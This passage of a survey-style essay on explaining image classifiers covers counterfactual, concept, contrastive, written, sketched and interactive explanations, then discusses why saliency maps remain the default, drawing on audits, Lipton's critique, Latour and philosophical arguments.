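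People who thought the background mattered weren't entirely wrong, since changing only the background flipped the network's answer 2.6% of the time, not far below the 3.9% for block shape. The researchers counted the background as irrelevant because changing it pushed the score in no consistent direction. The amount of visible change was also a poor guide to importance, since the counterfactuals changed block shape more than colour, although the network relied more on colour.

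People who saw concepts did worse than guessing on every attribute. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted on its own, but the highlighting often covered the whole animal, so it couldn't separate colour from shape. Saliency maps have the same weakness, although the experiment didn't test them. The result doesn't show that all concept methods fail, because these concepts had no names and were only weakly correlated with the network's score.

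The experiment sets a standard that later methods should have to beat, since anyone who can run a classifier can make a grid of its answers. But the questionnaire told participants the five attributes. Someone who audits a classifier of real photographs has to think of the attributes first, and a grid may be less useful when there are hundreds of possible attributes.

### Contrastive explanations

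Subtracting one class's map from another's shows which places favour "marsh wren" over "house wren", but not what about those places makes the difference. Concepts can supply a name. For a concept with direction $v_k$, one simple measure is how quickly the gap between two class scores changes along that direction:

$$D_k=v_k^{T}\,\nabla_z(S_c-S_d)$$

Suppose a small step towards "long beak" raises both wrens' scores by 0.5, while a step of the same size towards "white eyebrow" raises the marsh wren's by 0.7 and lowers the house wren's by 0.2. Subtracting the house wren's change from the marsh wren's gives 0 for the beak and 0.9 for the eyebrow. This is close to what an expert would say, but only if "white eyebrow" is among the concepts. If it isn't, another concept will get the highest number.

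Such explanations may also be unstable. Tilting the camera slightly shouldn't change the number of reasons a user gets. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) tests whether similar images get explanations of similar length, and whether the length stays the same after someone adds noise to an image or rotates it by 10 degrees.

On FunnyBirds, the benchmark with removable bird parts, ConEx scored 0.92 for distinguishing between classes, compared with 0.68 for Grad-CAM. But the researchers gave ConEx the benchmark's own parts, such as beak and tail, as its concepts. It would not have this help with real photographs.

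### Written explanations

Vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, can answer any question with an explanation in ordinary words, but their fluency makes it hard to tell whether the explanation is true. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, test such explanations by editing the image. If a model's explanation cites an umbrella as evidence that the image shows a beach, their program replaces the umbrella, asks the question again and checks whether the answer and explanation change accordingly. They found substantial gaps in faithfulness across 120 examples. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) examines the same problem in models that write out their reasoning step by step.

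Those models were explaining their own answers. A model that explains a separate classifier has even less information to use if it sees only the image and the label. It can describe a typical marsh wren without any information about what the classifier computed. *CAuSE* (2025) addresses this by generating the text from the classifier's internal representation of the input. This ties the text more closely to the classifier, but the representation contains much that the classifier may not use, so the text can still give the wrong reason.

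*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) starts from maps instead. It uses an extension of LRP to find the five filters in a network layer that contributed most to an answer, along with images that show what each filter responds to. For each filter, GPT-4o names the pattern its images share and describes how that pattern appears in the photograph. It then combines the five descriptions into a summary.

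One of their examples shows how easily the text can make a puzzling result seem sensible. GPT-4o named one filter's pattern "wooden cylindrical objects", but in a photograph of a cheeseburger the filter responded to the French fries. According to the text, fries look similar and often come with cheeseburgers, which made the network more confident. This may be true, but nobody tested it by removing the fries. GPT-4o's instructions allowed it to call a concept irrelevant, but they also listed several ways to connect a concept with the answer.

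The numbers in the text can also be misleading. For a photograph of a lizard, the summary gave the five concepts shares of 40.62%, 21.35%, 21.29%, 8.60% and 8.14%. These add up to 100%, so they seem to be shares of the five chosen filters' combined contribution rather than of everything that contributed to the answer. The summary didn't explain this.

Kůr and his colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate explanations of eight images. In 75% of the ratings, people agreed that the summary helped them understand the prediction, but they found it more helpful than the separate descriptions in only 33%. The study didn't test whether the volunteers could predict the network's answers or notice its mistakes.

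### Sketches

Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, replace the heat map with a line drawing. Their main example is a network that recognises facial expressions. It first predicts muscle movements, such as raised eyebrows, and then uses them to predict the expression. Grad-CAM locates each movement, and a program draws strokes there and adjusts them to make this quantity small:

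$$L=-\cos(e_s,e_x)-\lambda_t\cos(e_s,e_y)+\lambda_\kappa\,\kappa$$

A vision-language model called CLIP produces three lists of numbers: $e_s$ for the sketch, $e_x$ for the lines taken from the photograph and $e_y$ for the predicted label. The quantity $\kappa$ measures how curved the strokes are, and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance between the terms.

In a timed experiment, 176 people saw pictures for between a thirtieth and a sixth of a second, then named the expression and up to three muscle movements. At the shortest duration, people identified the network's answer significantly more often from the sketch than from the original photograph, although a simple outline of the face also did better than the photograph. At longer durations, the sketch helped people recall the muscle movements better than any other explanation did. Heat maps did worst, but people saw them without the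 photograph that is normally underneath.

The sketches therefore show the network's answer quickly. But the term with $e_y$ pulls the drawing towards the predicted label for most of the process. If the network labels a sad face as disgusted, the sketch may look more disgusted than the photograph, making the error harder to notice. Zhang and his colleagues didn't test whether people could spot such errors. They also describe the sketch as a rationalisation, drawn by steps outside the original classifier. In interviews with 19 people about faces and 10 about skin lesions, participants found the sketches intuitive or helpful for checking features, but some found the extra lines distracting or slow to read.

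### Letting people explore

An explanation could also let people choose what they want to know. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 people heat maps, concepts and prototypes as explanations for photographs of birds. Each type came in a fixed version and three interactive ones. The first interactive version had a slider that hid less important items. The second had an overlay that linked places in the photograph to the names of bird parts when people moved the cursor. The third had menus that let people change parts of the bird, such as the colour of its wing, and see how the prediction and explanation changed.

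Participants found it significantly easier to connect places with names using the overlay than the other versions, and they preferred the overlay to the fixed version. Twelve said the slider made the explanations less overwhelming. Twenty people thought the menus were useful for understanding the model's reasoning, and six used them to clear up confusion about the concept explanations, but twelve found them overwhelming. Six menus with two options each gave 64 possible birds, and people struggled to work out which change had caused which effect. In 61 of 72 trials, they changed one part at a time and usually put it back before trying another.

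These gains come from ratings and interviews, and participants did not rate their understanding of the model significantly higher with any version. The explanations were also mock-ups, so the birds and predictions changed as the researchers had planned. A real classifier's predictions might change less neatly. Panigrahi and her colleagues warn that people could keep editing until they find an explanation that confirms what they already believe.

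### What still has no good answer

No method yet explains well why training made the classifier use a particular feature. Prototype networks can match a head to one in a training photograph, but the match doesn't show why the network learned to rely on heads. The Pattern methods use training data to measure which regions vary with the output, but that doesn't give the reason either. In the JPEG experiment, the researchers knew why the network responded to compression only because they had compressed the photographs themselves.

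Explanations also do little to show when a classifier will be wrong. One prototype network, PIP-Net, can decline to answer when it finds no convincing match, which is useful for unfamiliar images. But if the classifier relies on image compression, it may find a convincing match for the wrong reason. The radiologists who wanted to know how often their system missed disease needed test results from patients like theirs, which an explanation of a single X-ray can't provide.

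Deciding whether to accept or contest a decision is harder still, because it depends on more than the classifier. Counterfactuals help most with this, and the EU's Court of Justice has suggested something similar for credit decisions. If adding a beard changes the answer to "non-blond", the person affected has a good reason to object. But a company that can generate several counterfactuals could send her the one with darker hair instead, which would not give her that reason.

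## Why are saliency maps still the usual answer?

Saliency maps are still the usual answer partly because they are easy to produce. An input gradient or a Grad-CAM map takes one backward pass through an existing network, and LIME and occlusion don't even require access to the inside of the model. The alternatives take more work. Developers must train a prototype network as a classifier in its own right, concept methods need a list of concepts with pictures of each, and counterfactual images usually need an image generator. Maps have also helped people find real faults, such as a classifier's reliance on the source tag in the horse photographs, and a developer who has caught one mistake this way has good reason to try again.

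This explains why someone looking for a fault would start with a map, but most published maps don't seem to serve that purpose. In the audit *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, 135 of the 175 papers (77%) used the maps only as pictures. Another 23 used them as part of a larger system, for example to help outline objects, and 17 used them to measure or evaluate something. The audit drew on only three collections of papers, and 54 of the papers concerned models that combine images with text, so the shares may differ for ordinary image classifiers.

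### How a technique stops being questioned

An abstract for a July 2024 conference suggests studying this habit with the ideas of Bruno Latour, a French sociologist who wrote about how laboratory results become accepted facts. Latour used the term "black box" for a finding or device that people use without question, forgetting the disputes that surrounded it when it was new. Computer scientists use the same term for a network whose workings nobody can follow. If the abstract is right, saliency maps have become black boxes in Latour's sense, and researchers are using them to explain black boxes in the computer science sense.

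The abstract argues that methods gained credibility through successive generations of papers, including papers that attacked them. This is plausible, because a critic who tests Grad-CAM, LIME and integrated gradients also reinforces the idea that these are the methods worth testing. As a remedy, the abstract proposes treating interpretability as what Latour called a "matter of concern". That means keeping a technique open to dispute, rather than treating it as a settled "matter of fact", and asking who relies on it and for what. The abstract announces an inquiry but reports no results, so its account is still a hypothesis.

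The audit offers a rough test of it. If Grad-CAM has become a black box in Latour's sense, researchers should apply it to new kinds of network without asking whether it still fits. These are the grounds that the 175 papers gave for using it on vision transformers:

| What the paper cited or explained | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
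| Its own justification, or earlier work that it followed | 26 | 15% |
| Earlier work with a justification, without saying whether it used that method | 18 | 10% |
| Only a code library | 17 | 10% |
| Nothing | 13 | 7% |

The missing details matter because "Grad-CAM on a transformer" can refer to many different calculations. The user has to choose a layer, where in that layer to read the numbers, and how to average the gradients. One standard transformer has 12 layers, with six possible places in each and two ways of averaging, which gives 144 maps of the same photograph. When the auditors made such maps for a picture of a terrier, some covered the dog, some its surroundings, and some looked almost like the reverse of the dog.

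The last layer, which Selvaraju and colleagues recommended for convolutional networks, can produce a nearly blank map with one of the two averaging methods, because the head receives only the classification token, not the patches. Middle layers often gave more plausible maps. A researcher who gets a blank map will naturally try another layer, and may stop at the first map that covers the dog. The audit doesn't show how often this happens, but readers can't rule it out when a paper omits the settings.

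These figures fit the Latourian account but don't prove it, because researchers short of space or time would also cite the original Grad-CAM paper without further comment, even if they privately doubted the method.

### Placated buyers and absent sceptics

Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, gives a less charitable explanation in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), which asked several researchers whether deep learning would ever be interpretable and whether it needed to be.

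Lipton thinks that the economic role of methods such as SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM is often to calm customers who are uneasy about trusting a model. He says that a close look at this unease usually turns up a concern that is hard to dispel, but a company can still reassure customers by saying that its models are trustworthy because it uses these methods. He adds that tests with people in realistic settings have given overwhelmingly negative results, and that companies adopt and market the methods anyway.

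Lipton then explains why researchers haven't stopped it. Reviewers at large machine learning conferences bid for the papers they want to review. Those who think interpretability research is confused don't bid for it, so the papers go to people who already believe in it, which he calls a "cycle of affirmation".

Lipton gives no figures for these claims, and the bids that could be used to test his claim about reviewers are normally confidential. Sceptics do get published, since *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* both appeared at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. His claim is more plausible for the many routine papers that add a heat map to some other result, because a sceptic has little reason to volunteer to review those. "Overwhelmingly negative" is also too strong for image classifiers. Grad-CAM helped people a lot in working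 out the husky classifier's rule, although most of the other experiments found little or no benefit.

Reviewers probably don't demand evidence that explanations help people, because few papers contain it. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to count the papers that do in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or a similar term. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". After dropping 16 that were off topic, they read the rest and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original total, had tested an explanation on people.

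The true share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for "human" or "user" followed by words such as "experiment", "test", "trial" or "interview", but not "study", so a paper whose abstract reported a "user study" and used none of the other phrases would have been counted as having no human test. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), whose search included "user study" and "participant", found 97 papers that assessed explanations with people. Suh and colleagues also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five papers included an evaluation with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. One in five is probably a better estimate for papers that propose new methods, because many of the 18,254 merely apply an existing one. None of these counts separates saliency maps from other explanations.

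The quality of the tests is another problem. Of the 128 papers with a test, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Suh and colleagues also found many evaluations that only asked people whether they thought something was explainable, or compared the new method with an obviously worse one. Some papers without a test claimed that their method didn't need one because it was explainable by design.

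Reviewers accept many papers on explanation without asking for evidence from users. Lipton's account predicts this, but it could equally happen if sceptics reviewed their full share of papers and the field had low standards. Experiments with people are slow and expensive, while an automatic score can be computed in an afternoon.

### Methods first, purposes later

Haufe and colleagues blame the order in which researchers work. They say that researchers typically start with an algorithm, then demonstrate its usefulness for various purposes on data and models they have selected. Because they choose the examples themselves, a success may be a coincidence. The main example Haufe and colleagues give is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues developed to help people decide whether to trust a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues didn't define which features a correct explanation would mark. The algorithm's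 output became the definition of importance, so nobody could say that LIME had marked the wrong features.

This criticism applies to some methods less than others. Zeiler and Fergus devised occlusion to answer a specific question, whether a network locates the object or relies on its surroundings, and its numbers have a clear meaning. Integrated gradients and SHAP were designed to meet explicit requirements, such as that the shares should add up to the score. Haufe and colleagues reply that such axioms are useful sanity checks but don't define what makes an explanation correct. This seems fair, because knowing that the shares add up does little for a birdwatcher unless she also knows what she can conclude from one of them.

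Haufe and colleagues want researchers to reverse the order by first asking stakeholders what they need to know, then turning each need into a formal problem, and only then designing a method and checking it against theory and data with known answers. Improvements in stability and presentation would come last. They acknowledge that nobody can prove mathematically that a formal problem captures what a doctor meant by her question, and suggest that people from several professions agree on the wording.

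The vagueness that Haufe and colleagues object to may be one reason saliency maps spread and are still the usual choice. A map that looks relevant to every question can go into a software library that thousands of people download, while a method designed for one question in one hospital has few potential users.

### Heat maps inside organisations

Most evidence about how maps are used comes from research papers, but companies and hospitals face other pressures. In *Why we need ‘explainable’ AI*, management researchers Steyer, Vuarin and Ben Mahmoud-Jouini studied how people in organisations use heat maps. They found that developers create the maps to spot bad reasoning in a system, but the people who receive them often use them to decide whether a particular answer is right.

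Steyer and colleagues illustrate the difference with four chest X-rays from a paper on a COVID-19 detector. The map highlights the lungs on three X-rays and the area around the collarbone on the fourth. A developer could use the fourth map as a reason to investigate how the detector works. A doctor might use it to reject that patient's result, or use the other three maps to accept those patients' results. Steyer and colleagues worry that a doctor who signs off on a diagnosis because of a map accepts responsibility based on a tool that wasn't built for that decision.

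They also report that heat maps seem to be becoming a standard response to pressure from regulators. In France, for example, a law of August 2021 requires the designers of certain medical algorithms to make sure that the algorithms' operation can be explained to users. An organisation under such a duty needs something to show, and a heat map is easy to produce. This resembles Lipton's idea of placating people, although the audience here includes regulators as well as customers.

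In another of their examples, however, a developer in internet advertising said that customers wouldn't buy an algorithm whose performance was below 95%. Her company therefore abandoned an algorithm that was easier to explain but less accurate, and chose a very accurate one. That algorithm then performed badly when shopping habits changed suddenly, such as on Black Friday. The high score was enough to reassure these buyers, so the company didn't have to placate them with an explanation.

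Steyer and colleagues describe their results as initial and don't say how many organisations they studied, so their work shows that this misuse of heat maps occurs but not how common it is.

### Can a simplified explanation bring understanding?

Critics often call post hoc explanations rationalisations. LIME, for instance, explains a complicated network with a linear formula that works differently and sometimes gives different outputs. Critics question why such a formula should help anyone understand the network.

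One philosophical defence replies that scientists learn from false models all the time. The ideal gas law,

$$PV=nRT,$$

relates the pressure $P$ and volume $V$ of a gas to its amount $n$ and temperature $T$, with $R$ a constant. The model behind it treats the molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract one another. No real gas is like that, yet a student who learns the law understands better than before why a sealed can bursts in a fire.

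According to the defence, there are three signs that a false assumption is a useful idealisation. It makes the model simple enough to grasp, it sets some factors to zero to show that they can be ignored, and it isolates one pattern from many others. LIME does something similar for each. It uses a linear formula, greys out the superpixels that don't matter, and considers only pictures close to the original.

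But physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, such as at very high pressure, whereas someone looking at a saliency map usually has no warning that it is failing. When LIME gives both of the zebra's striped patches values near 0, nothing in the map shows that the stripes still matter.

The defence concedes that different methods often disagree and that successful uses may be rare at present. It claims only that post hoc explanations can bring understanding in principle, and that people should judge each one like a scientific model, by how well it fits and predicts. LIME's formula makes predictions about altered pictures, which anyone can compare with the network's answers. A Grad-CAM map doesn't predict a score for any picture, so it is harder to judge this way. Alex Smola, another of the researchers interviewed by Goldblum and colleagues, similarly thinks that simplified explanations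 in general are worth having as long as nobody mistakes them for the truth.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) compares post-hoc methods with human experts. Experts often make good decisions but explain them badly, and studies have found that what they pay attention to can differ from the reasons they report. People trust experts anyway because of their record. Oh argues that it would be inconsistent to demand that an equally reliable machine give a complete account of its reasoning.

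This is a good argument for using a reliable classifier, but a weaker one for relying on its maps. An expert's record is a reason to trust her decisions, but it doesn't show that she explains them accurately, and the studies Oh cites suggest that she may not. By the same reasoning, a radiologist could trust a well-tested classifier and ignore its heat map.

Oh's fuller argument avoids some of this problem. It concerns models used for scientific research, where an explanation suggests a hypothesis that scientists then test. The explanation is justified if it leads to discoveries that hold up under testing. But the argument covers only methods that do better than chance at capturing the model's behaviour, so it can't reassure a user who doesn't know whether her map meets that condition. It also offers little to a patient whose doctor has no time to run an experiment.

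### Is the demand for explanations misplaced?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that the demand for interpretability is a mistake. She says the term has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that those who ask for it usually want something further, such as a justified decision or a system that doesn't discriminate. Interpretability is one possible way to get these things, but in her view people treat it as the goal and so overlook other ways. If she is right, saliency maps may persist partly because nobody has defined interpretability, which makes the demand for it easy to meet.

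Two of the researchers interviewed by Goldblum and colleagues hold milder versions of this view. Kyunghyun Cho considers interpretability very useful but not always necessary. Like the supporters of validation in medicine, he compares AI with drugs, but he adds that knowing how a drug works helps researchers guess which other patients will benefit, and this can make later trials easier. Max Welling points out that he boards aeroplanes without understanding their software, and says he would accept AI systems he doesn't understand if they were certified for their purpose. But he expects opaque reasoning to be unacceptable for some decisions that affect people's lives. Melanie Mitchell disagrees with both, and calls interpretability essential for judging whether a system is robust and trustworthy.

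Krishnan's advice to ask for the underlying goal works well when someone can measure that goal directly. A hospital that wants equal accuracy for men and women should compare their error rates, which doesn't require a saliency map. The advice is less helpful when nobody knows what to measure, as with the unnoticed tag in the horse photographs. A bank's customer also can't learn from an error rate why the software rejected her photograph.
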